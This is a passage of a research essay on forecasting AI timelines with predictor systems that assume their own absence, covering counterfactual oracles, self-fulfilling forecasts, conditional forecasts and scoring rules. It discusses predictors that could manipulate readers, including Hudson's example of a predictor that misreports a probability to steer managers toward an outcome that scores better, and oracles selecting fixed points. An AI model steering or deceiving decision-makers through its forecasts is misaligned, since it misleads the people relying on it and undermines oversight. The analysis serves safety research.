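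Corrections to AI's contribution moved these forecasts by 9 months to 2 years. None of them strictly corrected an omission, since the forecasters were changing their opinion of how much AI helps. They suggest that errors of a year or two are realistic when a forecast leaves out a large part of all AI labour, but they are not evidence that leaving out a single system among many would cause an error that large.

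### When uplift is a gauge

For its August update, the AI Futures Project also used a much simpler method with three numbers. Kokotajlo's present coding uplift is 2, the part above 1 doubles every five months, and he expects an Automated Coder to correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

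If the uplift today were 1.5 instead of 2, the date would be exactly five months later. At 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would be 23 months later. These delays follow the formula for the limit in Step 2 exactly, because the method forecasts when the uplift itself reaches a threshold.

This method uses uplift only to measure how capable AI has become. The extrapolation doesn't make research go faster when uplift is higher. A predictor that subtracted its own work from the measured uplift would conclude that AI is less capable than it is, and would forecast a later date for that reason alone. It would be conditioning on its absence. To intervene instead, it would have to leave the measured uplift unchanged and reduce only the speed of future research.

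### Forecasts that never had the term

Some well-known forecasts left out AI research labour without any safety instruction to do so. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain and when that much would be available, allowing for better algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the report's median as 2050. Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, estimated the requirement in the same way but added the automation of AI research. Davidson's model gave 2040 when he built it, and GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

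Cotra's and Davidson's models differ in other inputs besides AI labour, so the ten-year gap between their forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of leaving AI labour out. Updating Davidson's model with newer data on computing power and algorithms, with the AI labour term still in place, moves its median about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is because both trends had been faster than forecasters expected.

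### Leaving AI labour out of the past

AI labour can also be missing from the data that a forecast starts from, which makes the forecast too early. The AI Futures Project found this problem in its own model. When estimating how much research had produced the recent gains in AI, its forecasters had assumed that people would have achieved the present rate of progress without AI. In August it wrote that this assumption is "increasingly false" and would have made its forecasts too early.

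In the earlier capability index example, people alone add 10 points a year, people with AI add 13, and the milestone is 60 points away. Unaided research would take 6 years to reach it, but a forecaster who credits people with all 13 points would estimate 60/13, or 4.6 years. Adding AI's 30% speedup to that rate cuts the estimate to 3.6 years. If AI's help stays constant, the milestone is actually 4.6 years away, so the forecast is about a year early because it counts the same help twice.

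A predictor that assumes it never existed, but keeps the benchmark scores its copies helped produce, also credits people with those copies' work. If it then leaves its own labour out of the future too, the two mistakes shift the forecast date in opposite directions. In this example, the predictor supplies all of the help and the help stays constant, so the mistakes cancel exactly and the forecast is right. If the help is growing, they cancel only in part, and the forecast is late again.

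## Correcting the forecast by modelling similar systems

In the earlier examples, leaving out a tenth of AI's help made the forecast about a month late, while leaving out all of it made the forecast up to four years late. This suggests that a predictor that leaves itself out can reduce the error by modelling the other AI systems that do research and letting them take over its work. The forecast then omits only the work that nobody else would have done.

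In the opening case, the predictor would first remove the several thousand copies that write the laboratory's research code, then estimate what the laboratory would do without them. Its staff could go back to the company's previous model, buy access to a competitor's, or download an open model, whose published weights anyone can run. The chips that ran the copies could run the substitute. Finally, the predictor would forecast research at this laboratory, using the substitute, and at other companies, whose own models would still be working.

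### Total and marginal contributions

A system's total contribution is the time its work saves compared with a world in which nobody does that work. Its marginal contribution is the time saved compared with a world in which other systems take over as much of the work as they can. If the copies save 12 months, and a competitor's model in their place would have saved 10, their total contribution is 12 months and their marginal contribution is 2 months.

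If the system disappeared, the milestone would be delayed by the system's marginal contribution. A predictor that models its own removal and works out all the consequences should therefore arrive at a 2-month delay without any special correction. The 12-month error arises only if the predictor sets its own labour to zero and holds everyone else's constant.

Marginal contributions can't be added together. If two companies' models save 12 months between them and either alone would save 11, the marginal contribution of each is one month, but losing both would cause a 12-month delay. Each company's predictor could correctly estimate that its own absence would hardly matter, but concluding from the two estimates that AI labour hardly matters would understate its effect by most of a year.

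The size of the replacement also depends on whose milestone the question is about. A competitor's success counts if the question is when any company will automate AI research, but not if it is when this laboratory will. In the second case, the replacement consists only of models that the laboratory can run, and a competitor might refuse to sell it access to theirs.

### The lag argument

For milestones that any company can reach, there is a way to limit the marginal contribution without working out who would take over which task. Let A(x) be the date on which the leading laboratory reaches capability level x with its system's help, and B(x) the date on which its closest rival gets there. If the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's system, removing that system leaves B(x) where it was. The date on which somebody first reaches x then moves by at most the lag:

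L = B(x) − A(x)

The delay is shorter than L if the leader's staff get there before the rival by using a substitute, and zero if the rival was going to get there first anyway.

A lag can also be expressed as a share of AI's help. By the earlier delay formula, if the help doubles every d months, a lag of L months is equivalent to leaving out a fraction

f = 1 − 2^(−L/d)

With a doubling time of five months, a rival five months behind is equivalent to leaving out half of the help.

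### How far behind the rivals are

The shortest estimate of the lag comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI recorded 17 models that held the highest score between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. If one of them had never appeared and everything else had arrived on schedule, the highest score would have stayed the same until the next leader came out. A seven-week lag is equivalent to leaving out about 20% of AI's help.

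The assumption of "everything else on schedule" is doubtful when the next leader comes from the same company, because the missing model may have helped to build it. GPT-5, for example, led for 61 days before OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro overtook it. Epoch's scores and release dates also show how long each leader stayed ahead of other companies' models. GPT-5 did so for 103 days, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat it. For the six models that took the lead between August 2025 and March 2026, this time ranged from 23 to 103 days, with a median of nine weeks. Excluding successors from the same company raises the equivalent omission only to 25%. Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

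Open models are further behind, but they are a more dependable replacement because no company can refuse access to a model people have already downloaded. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open model with earlier closed leaders and found the latest date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, equivalent to leaving out 43% of the help. It was six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher than the closed leader's. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year Epoch AI reports for the frontier since September 2024, so four months looks like the low end.

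Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model 6 to 7 months behind closed models on hacking tasks.

All of these lags for open models are measured backward, as the time since the leader was where the rival is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), distinguishes this from the forward lag, which is the time the rival will need to reach where the leader is now. The lag argument depends on the forward lag, which can be much longer. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier by the backward measure.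 To match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April, Chinese developers would need about 11 months from that launch if their overall trend continued, or 8.6 months if Moonshot kept to its own faster trend. Both forecasts rest on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

| Measure of the lag | Lag | Equivalent share of AI's help left out |
|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of Epoch's index | 7 weeks | 20% |
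| Median wait for another company to do better | 9 weeks | 25% |
| Open models, statistical test | 4 months | 43% |
| Open models, strictly higher score | 6 months | 56% |
| Chinese developers, looking forward to Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 months | 70% to 78% |

Even near the bottom of the table, where the shares look alarming, the delays are far smaller than the 49-month error from leaving out all AI labour with the same doubling time. A predictor that models its rivals even roughly should avoid most of that error.

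Release dates don't show when a company first had a model, though. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch. Epoch's public ranking doesn't include Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead there on 23 April with a similar score. An observer inside Anthropic could have thought the company was two months ahead while OpenAI led the public ranking. But OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.5 before April as well. If every company holds its models back for the same length of time, release dates still give the right lags between companies, but outsiders can't check whether the delays are equal.

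### One laboratory far ahead

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the time rival laboratories needed to match it. A lead that long is equivalent to leaving out 80% of AI's help. Even if the predictor modelled its rivals perfectly, leaving out its own work could make its forecast wrong by nearly a year. No later model has led for as long as 100 days.

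A long lead could return if AI research labour becomes a large advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that frontier companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research than their competitors can. In April 2026 it described the gains as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but forecast that this would change within a few years. The gap between leaders and followers could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

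A predictor needs the lag at the milestone, which can be much longer than today's. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI are level now and the milestone is 30 index points away. By scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic's scores have been rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by 14.3. If both trends held, Anthropic would reach the milestone after about 14 months and OpenAI after about 25, a lag of 11 months. Without the estimated score for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's trend drops to 18.1 points a year and the lag to about 5 months. Straight lines through a few releases are a poor guide to the next two years, but they show why a predictor can't just use the current lag.

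This correction therefore works least well for a laboratory whose models are ahead of others because they do so much of its research. That laboratory's forecast is also the one outsiders would most want to see.

### Rivals that learn from the missing system

Rivals learn from leaders, whereas the lag argument assumes that the rival would have made the same progress alone. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes two main ways this happens, one of which is rebuilding a competitor's advance from public information, including gossip. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

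A company can also train its model on a competitor's outputs, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, while about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of a reasoning model's skill. It guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but probably not close it. But Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3, the most prominent recent case.

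If a rival depends even slightly on the leader's system, removing that system can delay a milestone by much more than the current lag between them. Suppose the leader will reach a milestone in 24 months and the rival in 28, a lag of 4 months. If 10% of the rival's progress comes from the leader's system, the rival alone would need 28 / 0.9 ≈ 31 months, so removing the system delays the milestone by up to 7 months. If the share is 25%, the rival would need 37 months and the delay can reach 13. A short lag may therefore mean that the rival is nearly as good as the leader, or that it is close behind because it copies.

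How much the rival loses depends on what it copies. It loses any of the missing system's outputs that it would have trained on, but it keeps the methods it copies from the leader's human researchers, because the absence assumption removes only the system. This distinction hardly mattered when people found nearly every method, but it matters more as AI systems find more of them.

### Rivals the predictor knows little about

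Even a publicly released model's capability can be hard to estimate. When Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 first used its result on another index to estimate its score on Epoch's index at 158.3. A direct calculation, made once a few of Epoch's own test results were available, gave 155.5. The 2.8-point difference is equivalent to more than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

Unreleased models are harder to account for. A predictor inside a laboratory may have detailed records of that laboratory's internal models but only published information about its competitors' models. If it compares the laboratory's newest system with competitors' released ones, it will overestimate how far they lag behind and underestimate how much of its work their systems would do in its absence. Its forecast of progress without itself will then be too late, even if it has judged its own work correctly.

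A sensible predictor would assume that its competitors also have models it hasn't heard of, and would consider a range of lags between internal models and released ones. The size of the correction is mostly guesswork, because companies have little reason to publish this lag.

### Several laboratories using one model

Suppose three laboratories rent the same model to write their research code, and a predictor running on that model at one of them is told to "assume that you do not exist". If this means that nobody ever built the model, all three laboratories lose their AI labour at the same time, so the predictor cannot count the other two as rivals that will carry on as before. It then has to measure the lag to the best model of a different origin.

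No published work seems to discuss this case, so this paragraph is inference. The result depends on what the predictor counts as itself. If it leaves out only the copy answering the question, the omission error is practically zero, since thousands of others keep working. If it leaves out every copy at one company, the error is that company's marginal contribution. Leaving out every copy everywhere makes the error larger still, and it is unclear whether the predictor should also leave out a competitor's model that trained on the omitted model's outputs. An operator would have to state which of these the instruction covers.

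Rubi and Johannes make a related distinction between two kinds of oracle. A causal oracle identifies itself with exactly one oracle and treats all others as given, including its own copies. An acausal oracle also takes into account that its copies will reason as it does. A causal oracle would therefore tend to include its copies' research in its forecast, as it would anyone else's. This makes the forecast date more accurate but is less good for safety, because the copies also make forecasts and will tend to give the same answer to the same question.

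### When the forecasting is replaced too

The most serious objection to this correction is that a rival that can take over the missing system's research can probably take over its forecasting too. That would bring back the influence that the absence assumption removes.

Rubi and Johannes consider a world without the oracle, in which people build another one and ask it instead. The oracle can expect this because being asked the question is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer. The second oracle also answers as if it didn't exist, so it predicts a third, and so on. Each oracle's answer then informs the answer of the one before it, and the process can end at a fixed point. Modelling existing rivals leads to the same result without anyone having to build a substitute.

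An invented example shows how. Suppose the chance that AI systems automate AI research by 2030 is 30% if nobody reads a forecast, and publishing a forecast raises it by half of the published probability, because investors respond. A lone oracle that assumes nobody reads its answer says 30%. An oracle that models one such rival expects people to read the rival's 30%, so it says 30% + 15% = 45%. Each extra layer of modelling moves the answer further:

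| Oracles in the chain | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 52.5% |
| 4 | 56.3% |
| Very many | 60% |

Publishing a forecast of 60% results in a 60% chance. An oracle that took its own influence into account would also have reached 60%. As in the semiconductor example, removing one oracle among many achieves little.

The lag argument also relies on the fact that the field barely changes when it loses one system. When an operator has close rivals, the lag is short, so leaving out the system's own work causes little error in the forecast date, but assuming the system is absent gives almost no protection. The assumption gives more protection when the operator's laboratory is far ahead, but the date could then be a year late.

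It is less clear how dangerous the fixed points are. The example has only one, and 60% is an honest answer. The risk arises when there are several. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that reaches a fixed point by accident may be safer than one that chooses it to serve an objective, though they consider the selection of fixed points poorly understood. They also expect fixed points to look good to the people who read them, because people tend to drop a plan when they learn it will end badly for them. They make an exception for forecasts that give each reader a reason to act in a way that makes things worse for everyone, as when a predicted fall in the market makes it rational to sell. AI timelines look like another exception. A company that reads that its competitors will automate research in 2028 has a reason to hurry, whether or not it likes where the race is going.

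### Keeping the labour and leaving out the forecasts

One reply is that a predictor can model other systems' research without modelling their forecasts. The operator would tell it to assume that other companies' models write code and run experiments as usual, but that nobody reads any AI system's forecast of this milestone. In the example, the answer is then 30% regardless of the number of rivals, and the predicted date still accounts for the replacement labour. People in the imagined world would also have no reason to build a substitute oracle, since they couldn't read its forecast of the milestone either.

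This seems right for coding agents, whose code doesn't contain a forecast of the milestone. It is less clear-cut for systems like Scientist AI, whose research help consists of predictions. A prediction that a training method will work is research labour, but investors can also learn something about 2030 from it. The operator could exclude statements about when AI will reach the milestone and keep statements about particular experiments. The statements it keeps would still have some influence as forecasts, though probably much less than a published date would.

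Training is harder because a laboratory can hide its own answers at random and learn from those cases, but it can't hide its competitors' answers. The companies could share a lottery that erased all of their answers to the same question, but they would have to cooperate and stop asking the question in other words. Without such a lottery, the predictor has to generalise from cases in which only some of the forecasts went unread.

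Another solution is to use Rubi and Johannes's simple stand-in, an oracle that always gives the same probabilities. It can't replace the research labour, but real rivals can supply that while the oracle supplies the missing forecasts. The predictor then describes a world in which people read a known, fixed forecast, so there is no chain to follow and only one answer.

The forecast depends on what the simple oracle says. If the oracle always gives 10% in the example, the forecast is 35%, and if it always gives 90%, the forecast is 75%. The difference is large only because investors in the example respond so strongly. If publishing a forecast raised the chance by a twentieth of the published figure, the two forecasts would be 4 points apart. Rubi and Johannes warn against letting the predictor choose the simple oracle, since it could then steer the result, but they think people could specify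 one quite easily. For AI timelines, a reasonable choice would be a survey of human forecasters from before the question was asked. People have already read and reacted to it, so the imagined world would stay close to the real one.

The operator then has to leave the simple oracle's forecast unchanged. If the simple oracle gives 50% and the predictor gives 55%, the operator will be tempted to replace the 50% with 55% because it seems more accurate. The predictor would then give 57.5%. Repeating the replacement would give 58.8%, and after a few more updates the forecast would be back at the self-fulfilling 60%.

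## Forecasts in which the system counts its own work

Modelling rival systems accounts for most of the missing research work, but works least well at a laboratory that is far ahead. The more direct remedy is to let the forecasting system count its own work.

### Delete the forecast and keep the system

The smallest change to the absence assumption is an instruction such as "suppose somebody deletes this forecast unread, but the system stays in use as planned". The forecast then includes the research done by copies of the system but, like a counterfactual oracle's forecast, can't be self-fulfilling.

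If managers consult the forecast each quarter when they decide how many copies to run, "as planned" is ambiguous, and the operator has to specify what the managers would do without the forecast. They might keep last quarter's plan, put off the decision or ask another model. Keeping last quarter's plan is the simplest assumption.

The forecast goes wrong if managers change the research plans because of it. Suppose the predictor puts the milestone in March 2031, assuming the present number of copies. The managers had hoped for 2029, so they double the number, and the milestone arrives in June 2030. The forecast would have been right if nobody had read it, but its date was nine months too late. The nine-month speedup is an answer effect, since it depends on somebody reading the forecast, but it also comes from work that the system does. Cancelling the answer effect therefore also leaves out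 any work that the forecast prompts. This omission probably matters little if managers read the forecast out of curiosity, and more if they use it to plan the research it is about.

### Dates for each level of use

Conditional forecasts avoid having to guess what the managers will do. The predictor gives a separate forecast for each level of use, and the managers supply the probability that they will choose it. With invented numbers:

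| Copies doing research | Median date | Chance by the end of 2030 | Managers' probability of this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2033 | 25% | 10% |
| As many as now | 2031 | 45% | 60% |
| Ten times as many | 2029 | 70% | 30% |

Weighting the chances by the managers' probabilities gives 50.5%, so the overall median falls at about the end of 2030. The forecast in the top row, which leaves the system out, is two years later than the one for present use. That difference is the error caused by the omission.

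The predictor could also estimate the last column. But the managers' choice depends on what they read in the table, so the predictor would have to forecast the effect of its own answer, which the table was meant to avoid.

Each row also has to present the number of copies as an order from the managers, not as an observation. A laboratory that runs ten times as many copies has probably found them worth running. If the predictor treats the number as evidence of that, the date in the bottom row will be too early, for the same reason that "this system was never built" made the date too late.

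*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a conditional forecast can be correct even when any single probability would be wrong. In its example, officials order social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half prevents the cases and a lower one lets them happen, so every single-number forecast is wrong. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials decide. The paper calls a conditional target like this forecast-invariant, meaning that, given the officials' reaction, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome.

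The table above is forecast-invariant only if readers would change nothing but the number of copies. If investors also send money after reading it, or a government intervenes, the chances in each row still depend on what the laboratory publishes. A table covering three levels of use and three levels of investment, each with and without a government halt, would need 18 rows.

A predictor rewarded for accuracy could also use the table to steer the managers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm that applies here with the labels changed. The managers want to reach a milestone by 2028, and their chance is 50% with many copies and 25% with few. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports both chances honestly, the managers choose many copies and its expected score is −0.69. If it reports 20% for many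 copies and still reports 25% for few, they choose few, and its expected score rises to −0.56 because a 25% chance is easier to predict than an even one. The managers don't discover the lie because they never try running many copies.

Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and subtracting from each one's score the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome then raises all their scores equally, so no predictor gains by bringing it about. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the managers can pick the option they prefer and get an honest forecast for it. Training on this objective improved accuracy in a toy environment and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. However, the main result assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Two predictors from different laboratories would know different things about AI progress, and one might still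 gain by steering towards the outcome it understood better.

### Released answers as interventions

The 2026 design for Scientist AI lets the Predictor reason about its own answers directly. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the probability Q that the Predictor computes from the value Q̃ that the system releases. The released value can be a number or a mark that the system withheld its answer. An operator can then ask for

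Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

This is the probability of y in context x if the system releases q as its answer to that question, where "do" marks an intervention. The system can still answer every other question by its usual rule, so the forecast counts the system's research work.

To count that work well, the Predictor needs an estimate of how much the work helps, and its design limits the evidence for this. The current version's answers can't have caused any record in its own dataset, because it gives them only later. Answers from earlier versions may have caused some, and their effects on research appear there as ordinary history. Bengio and colleagues also require every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already governed some past event. So the Predictor must apparently estimate its own contribution from what earlier systems contributed. That is reasonable if the new version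 does the same kind of research somewhat better. If it starts to choose research directions, which AI systems have hardly done so far, the records will contain little evidence of how much that helps.

When people react to forecasts, the system also needs a rule for which value to release. Bengio and colleagues want one that the Predictor would still give after taking the release into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

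They call this performative consistency. Several values may satisfy it, or none. The scaffold, the program code around the Predictor that controls what the system releases, must choose a value using explicit criteria that people can audit. It can release a value that is close to consistent if none is fully consistent, and if there are several, it may choose the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. This choice doesn't affect training, because the training target stays fixed whatever people do later.

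For AI timelines, that last criterion would build a safety policy into the forecast. Suppose forecasts of 30% and 70% would each be correct if published, and the Predictor predicts that early automation would be dangerous. The scaffold then releases 30%, which is an honest forecast but also keeps investors calm. Readers who took it for a neutral estimate wouldn't know that 70% would have been equally correct. Publishing the rule, or both numbers, would mostly solve this transparency problem.

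It is harder to say whether the Predictor itself might lean towards one of the values. Bengio and colleagues discuss a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes itself true, so a predictor could steer the marker anywhere. They show that if a predictor treats left and right symmetrically, as their formal definition of consequence-invariance requires, it can't pull the marker towards a spot on the right without pulling equally towards the mirror-image spot on the left. They concede that this symmetry still allows a pull towards the centre. "Earlier" and "later" aren't mirror images in the history of AI, so the symmetry probably gives a timeline forecast little protection. Protection then depends mainly on the simpler rule that training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause.

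Hudson argues that this rule may not be enough, because a model trained only on historical data might still begin to exploit its influence after release, when it knows it has some. Bengio and colleagues would reply that training gives the model no reason to develop this habit, so a dangerous pattern would have to arise by accident and across many answers at once. That reply addresses disasters that need coordination, but raising the forecast probability of one milestone from 30% to 70% might take only one answer.

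### Forecasts that stay correct once published

Heitzig, who objects that an unread answer describes the wrong world, would ask instead what will happen once people have read the forecast.

Suppose the chance of the milestone by the end of 2029 is 40% if nobody reads a forecast, and 0.3 + 0.4p once the laboratory has announced the probability p. If it announces 40%, the chance becomes 46%. If it then announces 46%, the chance becomes 48.4%. Further updates bring the forecast closer to 50%, the only value that is still correct after it is announced (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5). All of these figures include the copies' research, because the system keeps working throughout.

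Here 50% is the natural answer, but a problem arises when several different forecasts would each prove correct if announced. Heitzig describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, her chance of success becomes 10%. The same is true of 90% and, though only precariously, of 80%. The oracle's choice among these numbers affects her company, but her question gives it no grounds for choosing, and a capable system could learn to use that freedom.

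His remedy is to report a set of probabilities instead of one. If a reader acts on any narrower answer from the set, the resulting probability must still lie inside the set. The oracle has no choice about what to report, because it must give the smallest set that meets this condition. If the answer has to be an interval, then in the milestone case it runs from 40%, the probability if no one reads the forecast, to 50%, the self-consistent probability. A reader who acts on 40% makes the probability 46%, and one who acts on 50% makes it 50%.

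The interval's width comes from the effect of publication, so it isn't an error bar. If nobody reacted to the forecast, the interval would shrink to a single number, which could still be badly wrong about AI. In the milestone case, the interval is less useful than its upper end, 50%, because only that number still holds once published. Using the interval anyway gives a rule that also works for the founder.

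Even there, people have to choose the rule. In Heitzig's numerical version of the founder's case, the chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set covers about 10% to 26% plus some scattered values up to 40%, and leaves out both 80% and 90%. A more even-handed rule, which includes every self-consistent number, gives 10% to 90%. Heitzig calls the choice of rule a real modelling decision, and cares most that somebody makes it in advance so that the oracle can't.

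The result that the interval runs from the unread probability to the self-consistent one assumes continuity, but also that a higher announcement never lowers the resulting probability and that announcing a range provokes no reaction outside the reactions to the numbers in it. AI timeline forecasts could easily break the first of these two further conditions, because a forecast of early automation may prompt governments or the laboratories to slow down. Suppose the unread chance is still 40%, but the chance after an announcement of p is 0.7 − 0.4p. Announcing 40% leads to 54%, announcing 54% leads to 48.4%, and the numbers zigzag towards 50%. Heitzig's method still covers linear reactions like this one, but the interval becomes 40% to 54%, which extends past the self-consistent 50%.

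Sudden reactions to a forecast are a harder problem. Suppose the milestone has a 70% chance unless the published figure is above 50%, in which case governments halt training and the chance drops to 20%. No single published figure can be correct, because a figure above 50% lowers the chance to 20% and any other figure leaves it at 70%. If people react to a range as they would to some number within it, the smallest range certain to contain the resulting chance is 20% to 70%, which is too wide to be of much use. A conditional forecast of "70% without a halt and 20% with one" is far more informative, so this kind of forecast seems better wherever the likely reaction is one big decision.

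Heitzig's method also works for quantities other than probabilities, such as medians. A laboratory could report that the median date lies between, say, early 2030 and early 2031, depending on how readers take the forecast.

### Why scoring for accuracy is not enough

One might hope to get self-consistent forecasts simply by rewarding accuracy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this generally fails, even if only one self-consistent answer exists and people react only mildly. With the reaction 0.3 + 0.4p, the quadratic score happens to favour the correct 50%. But lower the constant slightly, so that the chance is 0.27 + 0.4p, and work out the expected penalty for each report:

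| Announced probability | Resulting chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (stays correct) | 45% | 0.2475 |
| 35% | 41% | 0.2455 |

The best-scoring report is 35%, six points below the 41% chance that results from it. Understating the chance makes the milestone less likely and so easier to predict, which improves the score slightly more than the inaccuracy lowers it. When the chance changes linearly with the report, the best report's error is the strength of the reaction (0.4 here) times the report's distance from 50%, as long as the best report isn't 0% or 100%. The error is zero at 50%, so the best report in the first case was honest only because it happened to be 50%.

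For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small, provided there is a known limit to how strongly people react. These rules are impractical for training because they have to penalize the same mistake enormously more at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes, and a timeline forecast has an outcome for every year. Splitting the forecast into yes-or-no questions, such as "by 2028" and "by 2029", might help, but each answer would affect the others' outcomes, and the two-outcome result doesn't cover that.

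The errors can be large. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly chosen reactions, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. The reactions were invented, so this shows only that such errors can occur in more than a few unusual cases.

Training can still produce self-consistent forecasts even if it never rewards the predictor for influencing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a method that holds the outcome's probabilities fixed while it finds the best forecast, then updates the probabilities to reflect the effect of that forecast, and repeats. In the milestone case, the forecasts are 40%, 46%, 48.4% and so on, approaching 50%. A laboratory would get the same series without special training if it issued a forecast every month and the predictor always assumed that people had read last month's forecast but nobody would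 read the new one. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the starting point determines which one the series reaches, and the predictor's score doesn't affect this.

### Asking the same predictor twice

Bengio and colleagues compare a predictor's normal operation with withholding every answer. An operator could apply this comparison to AI progress by getting forecasts from the system that include and exclude its own work. The difference would be the system's estimate of its own contribution. Nobody appears to have run such a test, so the details below are suggestions.

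Dates are a poor place to start, because nobody will know the answer for years and the gap depends on how fast AI's help grows. A short-range question is easier to check, for instance how many points the laboratory's best model will gain on a capability index in the next six months. The operator would assume in every version that nobody reads this forecast, so that only the work differs. With invented answers:

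| Assumption for the next six months | Predicted gain |
|---|---|
| The system works as usual | 8 points |
| The system stops, and the laboratory uses the best substitutes | 7 points |
| The laboratory uses no AI for research | 5 points |

Comparing the first two rows gives the system's marginal contribution, a speed-up of 8/7, or about 1.14. Comparing the first and last rows gives the uplift from all AI labour at the laboratory, 8/5 = 1.6, which happens to match the estimate that follows from METR's evidence on Anthropic. Outside measurements also capture this total uplift. Someone who compared 1.14 with 1.6 would conclude that the system's forecast badly understates its own contribution, when the lower figure may only reflect an allowance for substitutes.

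If all three rows show the same gain, the predictor is probably extending a trend regardless of the instruction. If the last two are far too low, it may be treating the system's absence as a sign that research is going badly. To test for that, the operator can ask under each assumption whether a rival had already trained a better model by September 2026. An order to stop work from tomorrow can't change what a rival did last month, so the probability should be the same each time.

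Only the top row can be scored. After six months the laboratory can compare the 8 points with what happened, but it has no outcome to compare with the 7 or the 5, because the system was working. Hudson notes that forecasts about options a decision-maker doesn't take are likewise never scored. Heitzig leaves a related question open, since only the forecast that a laboratory publishes can be compared with an outcome. The 0.4 in the milestone example would have to be estimated from announcements about other questions or from the predictor's general knowledge of how people react.

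Withdrawing the system from randomly chosen teams would show how research goes without it, but only on a small scale. Measured uplift doesn't show this either, because it also depends on a judgement about how the work would have gone without AI help, which nobody observed. A predictor whose data include METR's assessment might simply repeat it, so comparing the predictor's estimate with the measurement is more informative if its data end before the measurement was published.
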